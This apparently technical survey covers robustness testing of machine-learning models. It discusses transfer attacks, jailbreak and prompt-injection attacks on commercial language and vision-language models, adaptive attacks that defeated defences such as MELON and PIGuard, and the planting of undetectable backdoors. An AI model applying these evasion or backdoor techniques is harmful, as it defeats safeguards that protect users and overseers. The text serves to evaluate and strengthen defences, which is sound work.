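Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware. They trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, using regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a model's outputs smooth, to control complexity. The simple versions had smaller gradients and resisted attack better, and on average they were also better surrogates. A complex model's loss has many small peaks that depend on its particular training sample, so an attack that climbs one of them may fail on a target that lacks that peak.

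The digit surrogates worked almost as well when Demontis and colleagues trained them on a fifth of the data, without querying the target. The attacks even fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees and have no gradient. One tree's output depended on whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the output.

Later evidence on simple surrogates is mixed. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that surrogates trained to be smooth outperformed even those trained by the same method as the target. But *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study in real computer-vision settings, concluded that similarity between surrogate and target does not straightforwardly explain transfer. Starting from a pretrained surrogate improved targeted attacks but not untargeted ones. The one-step FGSM transferred well, perhaps because an attack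 fitted too closely to a surrogate also exploits its quirks.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises another explanation for why attacks transfer, which is that models trained on similar data learn the same patterns, and these patterns predict the label but are easy to disturb. This is compatible with the formula, since shared patterns would make the gradients point the same way. The survey adds that targeted attacks rarely produce the chosen label on another model. This does little to protect a malware detector, because it has only two labels.

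### The same weights

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attack on the input has the same effect on any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal values differ.

An attack on one network's activations is not guaranteed to work on another network. If the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The effect on the second network is typically about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the effect on the first, where $H$ is the number of activations. For 4,096 activations, that is 1.2%. An activation attack on a public model is therefore poor evidence of how the attack would affect a product with different internals.

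An attack can fail to transfer even between models with identical weights because of the components around the model, such as a resizing step or a filter. Compressing the weights seems to matter much less. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that storing fine-tuned language models at 4 or 8 bits per weight instead of 16 changed the success rate of a transfer attack by at most 6 percentage points.

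### Fine-tuned descendants

Almost half the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned a third-party model, so fine-tuned models matter most for the hub argument. Tan and colleagues took eight public chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets for general instructions, coding and mathematics. They then tried to make the fine-tuned models comply with 100 harmful requests. The attacker had the original public model but could not query the fine-tuned version.

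| Where the attacker computes the attack | Greedy coordinate gradient | AutoDAN, an evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| On the descendant itself | 50% (30% to 70%) | 60% (7% to 100%) |
| On the public ancestor | 22% (9% to 40%) | 37% (3% to 79%) |

The figures are average success rates across the eight families, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private cut the success of these two attacks by roughly half, a modest benefit. The benefit was smaller against an attack that Tan and colleagues designed to carry over to descendants, which averaged 76%, more than either ordinary attack achieved with the descendant's own weights. Further training on human preferences lowered this attack's success by 5 to 13 points.

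Ordinary attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker knew which model the target was descended from. Prompts computed on Llama 2 7B and its relative Vicuna succeeded 40% of the time on descendants of Llama 2 7B, but 1.4% of the time on descendants of Llama 3 8B and 2.8% on those of Qwen 2.5.

Fine-tuning probably preserves weaknesses because it changes little inside the model. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of one small Llama model, saved at different points in three fine-tuning runs. The internal values of any two versions had a similarity score above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions, while independently developed models scored below 0.05. Even activation attacks carried over between the 13 versions.

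An inherited weakness can fade with more training. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) computed a jailbreak image, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, on a model that had seen its training data once. That model's answers scored about 87.5% for harmfulness. After two more passes through the same data, the same image produced a score of about 40%, close to the model's 30% without any attack. A developer therefore can't assume that a transfer rate measured on a lightly fine-tuned language model applies to a heavily retrained image model.

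### Unrelated models for the same task

An attacker who can't download the model that the target was built from must use a surrogate, a model that someone else trained for the same task. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested how much this weakens attacks. They built classifiers for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the source of the training images (Google or Bing), the architecture (one of three), and the balance between the two classes. In about 13,000 tests, attacks were noticeably weaker when the surrogate and target differed in any of these ways. Simple image changes that need no surrogate did well by comparison.

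That agrees with the phone-app study by Zhou and colleagues, in which surrogate-based attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time. But a low average gives little protection when the attacker can choose among many surrogates. The tests of PubDef, a defence built for this situation, used 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms. The strongest of the 264 combinations reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0%. Public ImageNet models share much of their training data, so this case favours the attacker.

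### PubDef

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should use ordinary security to stop most attacks and train the model against the rest. They assume an attacker who has every public model for the task but lacks the product's weights and training data. This attacker also cannot train or fine-tune a model, or run an attack that needs many queries.

One study models the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender picks a model to face them. In a small version using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the attacker had four public models and the defender had four models, each trained to resist attacks made on one of the public models. If both sides choose at random with the best possible odds, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked images correctly. A single model trained on all four attacks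 did much better, scoring at least 90.4% against each.

PubDef extends that idea. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f(x'_i),y\big)\Big]$$

where $x'_i$ is the image after attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses that attack. In practice, Sitawarin and colleagues usually drew one attack at random for each training step. The attacks come from fixed public models, so the developer can compute them once, before training starts. Ordinary adversarial training has to recompute its attacks as the model changes, and takes about twice as long.

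The researchers did not need to train against all 24 public models. They took one from each of four groups: ordinary models, models trained to resist noise and blur, and two kinds of adversarially trained model. For ImageNet they could use only three groups. They trained with PGD attacks alone, then tested against all 264 combinations.

| Model | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, strongest transfer attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, strongest transfer attack |
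|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

If every error is equally harmful, these ImageNet figures imply that PubDef outperforms the undefended model once about 3% of inputs are transfer attacks of this strength. For adversarial training, the threshold is about 32%.

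The variety of the public models mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained to resist noise and blur lowered robust accuracy by 31.7 points, while using all 24 models instead of four raised it by about one point.

PubDef's gains depend on the assumption that attackers can neither see its weights nor send it many queries. PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0% when the attacker has its weights. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy against this attack to 79.8%, slightly above adversarial training with the same noise. But the noise also cut its accuracy on ordinary images from 96.1% to 88.9%, so a product that accepts many queries loses much of PubDef's advantage.

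The ban on surrogate training is harder to enforce than a query limit. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could collect data, label it with the product's answers and train a private surrogate. Their code is public, so the attacker could also train the surrogate with PubDef's method. That surrogate would probably resemble the product more closely than any of the 24 public models did. A developer who uploads a PubDef model to a hub also gives attackers another public model to use against other PubDef users.

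The 63.0% figure may also make the defence look stronger than it is, even under its own rules. It comes from the single combination that did best over the whole test set. An attacker who can submit several versions of each image could try a different combination when the first fails, and would fool the model on more images.

### From open to closed language models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient to compute text suffixes on open models, then used the suffixes on closed ones. Gupta and colleagues report that suffixes computed on Vicuna raised harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same suffixes would work today.

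Some attacks still transfer between language models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), 28 of 40 conversations that had worked on an open model also worked on GPT-5 without adaptation, though only 7 did by a stricter measure of harm. An automated search found those conversations without using gradients. Attacks again transferred better in some directions than in others, and larger open models were usually, but not always, more useful for finding attacks that transferred.

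### Images and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. Usually an image encoder, often a public one such as CLIP, turns the image into numbers, and a small connecting network passes them to a language model. A public encoder is an obvious surrogate for attackers to use, but early attempts to jailbreak models this way mostly failed.

Schaeffer and colleagues worked with more than 40 open models and looked for a single image that would make a model answer many harmful requests. They always succeeded on the model they attacked. The images had almost no effect on other models, even ones with the same encoder or the same language model, and attacking eight models at once did not help. The images transferred well only when the eight models were near copies of the target.

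Gupta and colleagues suggest that the connecting network places images differently inside each model, so an image attack behaves like an activation attack, which seldom transfers to other models. Text, by contrast, enters every model in the same form. In their tests, text suffixes computed on two open vision-language models worked on other models up to 100% of the time, but never worked on some.

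The failure of image jailbreaks to transfer between models now looks less general than it did in 2024. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images computed on one open model succeeded on average 17% of the time on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 52% and 69% on two commercial platforms. Both papers used language models to judge success, so the exact rates are uncertain.

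Transfer attacks can also make a model misdescribe a picture. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, change an image slightly so that several open encoders map it close to a picture of something else. In their examples, commercial models then describe the other picture. The attack outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and closed models.

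Older attacks can quickly lose their effect. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested an earlier method, M-Attack, which succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o but 2.1% on GPT-5.4. However, its success rate rose from 9.3% on Claude 4.6 to 13.2% on Claude 4.7, so newer models were not always safer.

### Choosing surrogates

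A developer can choose surrogates better than an outsider can, because the developer can compare them directly with the product.

1. If the product has a public ancestor, start there. Fine-tune a few more copies of it on other data and attack those too, as an attacker could.
2. Otherwise, list the public models for the task and pick a varied set. Include different training methods, a smooth or strongly regularised model, and one with the product's architecture. The strongest attack on PubDef's ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, came from another ResNet-50.
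3. For products that read images, include the likely encoder. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks shopping agents, success fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to between 39% and 52% on three others.
4. Compute $\cos\theta$ between each surrogate's gradient and the product's on ordinary inputs. This is much quicker than running attacks, and shows which surrogates deserve the most effort. An outsider can't do this, so report separately how well a surrogate chosen without it would have done.
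5. Attack several surrogates together. In the shopping-agent study, one surrogate gave 13% to 16% success on GPT-4o, two gave 41% and four gave 45%.
6. Use the whole perturbation budget. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate often falls just short on the product.
7. Run simple attacks as well as elaborate ones, and compare them with plain blur or noise.
8. Submit the results to the complete product, within the query budget.

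### Reading a failed transfer

When the attack fails, the developer can use the product's weights to find out why.

| Result | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack also fails on the surrogate | The attack is weak | Repair the attack before drawing any conclusion |
| It fools the surrogate, and a white-box attack fools the product's model within the same budget | The surrogate is too different | Try closer surrogates, and treat secrecy as the main protection |
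| It fools the surrogate, but a white-box attack on the product's model fails | The model is robust within this budget, or the white-box attack is faulty | Check the white-box attack |
| It fools the product's model alone, but not the whole product | Resizing, compression or a filter stops it | Include those steps when computing the attack |
| The product gives a wrong answer, but not the chosen one | Targeted attacks carry over less often | Report targeted and untargeted rates separately |

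If the surrogate is too different from the target, the developer can use the experimental design of Alecci and colleagues, who list eight cases according to whether the attacker matches the target's data source, architecture and class balance. The developer can train a surrogate for each case, although an attacker wouldn't know which one applies. If, for example, the attack success rate rises from 10% to 60% when the surrogate uses the product's training data, but barely changes when it uses the product's architecture, the developer should guard the data closely and can disclose the architecture with little added risk.

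An attack can also fail because of its loss, which makes the target model look more robust than it is. The simplest version of the attack in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* succeeded 18.2% of the time, and adding one term to its loss raised that to 55.6%. Changing the surrogate's encoder mattered less, as success stayed between 50% and 60% for the three encoders the researchers compared. A tester who sees a low success rate should therefore try another loss before looking for another surrogate, and should repeat the test when a model more closely related to the product is published on a model hub.

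## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A white-box attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a model was robust when the attack was just weak, so testers need to check the attack before treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90. Robust accuracy is at most 50%, because the tester has 40 new failures in hand, but a better attack might break some of the remaining 50 images. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound. A lower bound takes a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the answer. If someone proves this for 30 of the images, then

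$$\underbrace{30\%}_{\text{proved safe}} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \underbrace{50\%}_{\text{not yet broken}}$$

and the other 20 images remain undecided.

The two-pixel classifier of cats and dogs has a logit gap of $2x_1 - 3x_2$, which is 0.3 for the cat image (0.6, 0.3). If each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, the gap can fall by at most $5\epsilon$. This proves that when $\epsilon$ is below 0.06, no attack, known or unknown, can make the classifier label this image a dog.

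Formal verification extends this reasoning to networks. The simplest method calculates the range that each internal value can take, layer by layer, and checks whether the right class always gets the highest score. The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose each input can vary by $\pm\epsilon$, one layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $a - b$. Since $a$ and $b$ can each vary by $\pm 2\epsilon$, the method allows $\pm 4\epsilon$ for the difference. But $a - b$ equals $2x_2$, which varies by only $\pm 2\epsilon$. These errors build up over many layers, and the method then fails to prove that a robust model is robust. More exact methods take much longer to run, so developers who want proofs usually train the model to be easy to verify.

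When developers have proved a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, a strong attack can give an upper bound close to it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks left it with 93.96%, so the true figure lies between these two values, which are 0.64 points apart. The developers' own, weaker attack had given 96.38%.

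Making a model provably robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images more when the images are photographs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a verified model for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with a proved accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. The range between these figures is even narrower, but the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the best models without proofs classify over 93% correctly.

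### Proofs from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives proofs for larger networks by changing how the model answers. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the input to change that answer. If the noise on each value has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the answers (more than half), then no change shorter than

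$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 84\%$, the safe length is 0.5. The guarantee works because a short move shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the shares can't change much.

The developer has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the safe length the developer can claim. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, that length is only about $2.5\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, it rises to about $3.8\sigma$.

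On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues proved 49% accuracy against changes shorter than 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about a third of one brightness level. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified defences of this kind usually don't cover all the changes too small for people to notice. The kind of change covered also depends on the type of noise. With Gaussian noise, the proof limits only the change's overall length. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that uses other types of noise to cover regions of other shapes.

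The proof applies only to the noisy vote, not the original network, so the developer has to deploy the slower, noisy version. Attackers can use the same calculation. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by how far the altered input can move while the classifier provably stays wrong.

Most developers have no useful proof of their models' robustness, so they must rely on the upper bound they get from an attack, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

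### Masked gradients in seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been reported to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models chosen in the original papers. The other two used forms of adversarial training.

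Gradients can fail in three ways. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the input through so many calculation steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, but occasionally flips one digit. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" combined this defence with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its own white-box attack. It also reported that attacks transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those attacks too, so the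 lower figure was a sign that the white-box attack was too weak.

Athalye and colleagues ran the model normally but used a smooth stand-in for the encoding when they calculated the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It cut robust accuracy to 30%. A model trained adversarially without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to attack. An attacker who ignores the rounding step in the two-pixel classifier is using the simplest form of BPDA.

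Randomness takes a different remedy. One defence enlarged each image by a random amount, up to about 10%, and then placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its authors' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can average the gradient over a sample of $n$ random draws $t_i$:

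$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

This method, called expectation over transformation, cut the accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times out of ten. For another randomised defence, averaging over ten random draws at each step gave a useful gradient.

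### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, nearly all papers on new defences began to report adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although most of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Often, the researchers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own.

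One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the loss jumps up and down, and its slope at any one point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. The best version's reported robust accuracy was 50.0% after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Their attack ran the model about two million times per image, which was allowed because the threat model didn't limit computing power.

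Another defence tried to detect attacks by adding noise to an input and measuring how the logits changed. It worked well on standard attacks because it detected two signs that an attacker could avoid leaving. PGD pushes an input deep into the wrong class, which makes the model unusually confident. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the model's answer.

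Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The detector had supposedly caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught 17% of these, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise while computing the attack, it caught none.

In a third case, the weakness was a complicated classifier's own randomness. The classifier gave the wrong answer on some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting one of those images until it was misclassified.

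The techniques in these attacks were all well known by 2020, but the original tests had lacked attacks designed around each defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate the design of such attacks, since no single strategy broke all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein automated as much of it as they could. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

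- PGD with the ordinary training loss, and a rule that adjusts the step size automatically
- The same method with a new loss, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, the random search that sees only scores, with 5,000 queries

The new loss is for models whose logits are so far apart that the gradient of the training loss vanishes. Croce and Hein divide the gap between the right class and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

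$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. For logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, it is still −0.5.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same input. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for 8.

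The individual attacks often disagreed, as these three CIFAR-10 models show. The figures are robust accuracies, and lower ones mean a stronger attack.

| Model | PGD, training loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | Any of the four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with an unusual loss | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
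| Standard adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

The first model would have looked almost perfectly robust to a tester who ran only PGD with the ordinary training loss. On k-winners-take-all, the black-box search beat all three gradient attacks, and FAB caused no errors on images that the model had classified correctly. On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results and all beat the black-box search, which is what a tester should hope to see.

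RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where somebody has found one. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

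The second-placed CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse, supports Tramèr and colleagues' view of automation. It adds an extra operation to an adversarially trained network, and it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.10% once testers used BPDA to get past that operation. A model further down the list dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers computed attacks on the network it was built from. Croce and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. A developer can use it to catch careless settings, but it doesn't replace an attack written for the specific defence.

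### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who defended language models largely returned to the testing methods of 2017. They tested against a fixed list of known attack texts, or ran a general attack algorithm with little computation. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of the twelve, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

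Some of the defences aim to stop jailbreaks. Others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The twelve fall into four groups, with one example of each here:

| Approach | Example | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
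| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | 96% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Uses a second model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | Runs the model again on a hidden task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The prompt-injection defence MELON shows how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once without it. It raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times, since an action that doesn't depend on the request probably came from an injection. Attackers who knew this quickly learned to write instructions that applied only in the run with the user's request.

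Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a text, score it and improve on the best attempts.

- The gradient attack was greedy coordinate gradient.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, which gets a higher reward when its texts come closer to success.
- Search keeps a varied pool of promising texts, asks a language model to rewrite them, and has another model score the results from 1 to 10.
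- Human testers wrote their own attacks in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The search results also show that a fixed list of attacks can reveal little. With no defence added, a standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time on the same tasks. With one of seven defences added, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Some of the defences therefore slowed this search down, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget would overcome them.

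People did better than the search. Both had tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each, and at least one person succeeded on every one. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

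### When gradients are not the best attack

Nasr and colleagues ran a gradient attack against only one of the twelve defences, a protective prompt called RPO. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the reinforcement learning attack. They still consider gradient attacks unreliable on language models, where the effect of a change in wording is hard to predict.

This is consistent with the nesting of access levels, because a white-box tester can also run black-box attacks, and the strongest attack may be one that doesn't use the gradient. A white-box report on an image classifier would be incomplete without gradient attacks. Readers learn very little from a report on a language model that includes only gradient attacks, so the tester should also use search, reinforcement learning and skilled human attackers.

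Access can still help these other attacks. Reinforcement learning can work from outputs alone, but against several defences Nasr and colleagues included the probability the model assigned to the target text in the reward, which requires access to logits. Against the filters, they gave the search each filter's confidence score. A tester who has the weights can supply such signals even if the product doesn't expose them.

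### Testing practice in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that fixed tests are misleading. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using a language model attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model under attack to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it.

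Those 15,000 attacks weren't independent samples, because each built on earlier ones. If they had been, the true success rate would be below 0.02% with 95% confidence. A different attacker might also try something this one didn't. The result is therefore strong evidence that the filter is robust, but it is still an upper bound on its robustness.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of evidence. Its system stopped 94% of injected instructions from a fixed set, but the paper gives that figure little weight until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence. It offers a proof of a narrower property, that an attacker can never authorise an action. None of the adaptive attackers authorised an action, including one with full inside information.

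Researchers still vary in how thoroughly they test defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new reinforcement-learning attacker for each combination of model and defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tested its defence, which rewrites prompts before the model reads them, only against fixed attacks. The paper states explicitly that it does not claim robustness to an attacker who knows the rewriting rule.

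### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, which are the first five rows here. The later tests suggest the other three.

| Sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats the white-box one | The gradients are masked | Find the step that spoils them and use BPDA |
| A one-step attack beats PGD | PGD is getting stuck | Try other step sizes, more restarts and another loss |
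| An unlimited budget doesn't reach 100% success | The attack or its code is faulty | Repair it before reporting anything |
| Random changes find failures that the gradient attack missed | The gradient attack is searching badly | Add a score-based or label-only attack |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The attack isn't using its budget | Check the step size, then plot accuracy against budget |
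| More steps or restarts lower robust accuracy | The attack stopped too early | Continue until the result settles |
| Two losses give very different results | At least one has a poor gradient | Use both, and count an input as broken if either works |
| The same input gets different answers | The defence is random | Average over many draws, and state how often the model must fail |

The test with an unlimited budget is easy to run, and its result is hard to dispute. If an attacker may change every pixel of a handwritten digit by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn the whole image a uniform grey, from which no classifier can read a digit. Yet standard attacks with this budget failed to reduce accuracy to zero on one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. The tester can conclude from such a result that the attacks were failing, without knowing how the defence works.

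Deciding how many steps and restarts are enough takes more judgement, because almost any attack improves slightly with more of them. A 0.2-point drop in accuracy after four times as many restarts is probably harmless. On RobustBench, the accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers gave Square Attack 30 restarts, so the first figure greatly overstated the defense's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues report that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

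Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as conclusive, even though some defences that add random noise mask gradients without showing these signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

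Testers should also check that an attack's apparent successes are real. When Nasr and colleagues rewarded an attacker for making a model likely to output a certain phrase, the attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repeated string, but revealed nothing useful about the defence. Models that judge whether an answer is harmful can also mistake a failed attack for a success, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

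### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Even a strong attack can miss a weakness that somebody has hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to change the model's answer. It then sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they request, that guarantees approval.

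Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If the fine details of an application contain a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A bank that can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, and cryptographers believe no efficient method can do this.

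Someone who reads the weights might notice the added check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also give ways to hide a backdoor from a white-box tester. The company trains the model exactly as promised but tampers with the random numbers that the training method uses. For two simple types of network, a tester with the weights and the training data still can't efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this is a strictly stronger guarantee than hiding the backdoor from a tester who can only query the model. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as much of modern cryptography does.

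This limits proofs of robustness as well as attacks. If a company could plant such a backdoor in a training method that normally produces perfectly robust models, every input to the tampered model would have an adversarial example, so a correct verifier could never certify it. An efficient verifier that certified the honest models would therefore distinguish them from the tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. Any certificates an efficient verifier issued would still be true, but it could hardly ever certify the honest models, even though they are robust.

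The white-box result is much narrower than the black-box one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, unlike the pretrained models people download. Later constructions for general networks rely on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the secret key in one of the 2022 constructions gives no real advantage, because an attacker can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without it.

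Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the tampered models from honest ones. Unlike the bank's backdoor, theirs lets the trainer change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could hide something the model should have noticed.

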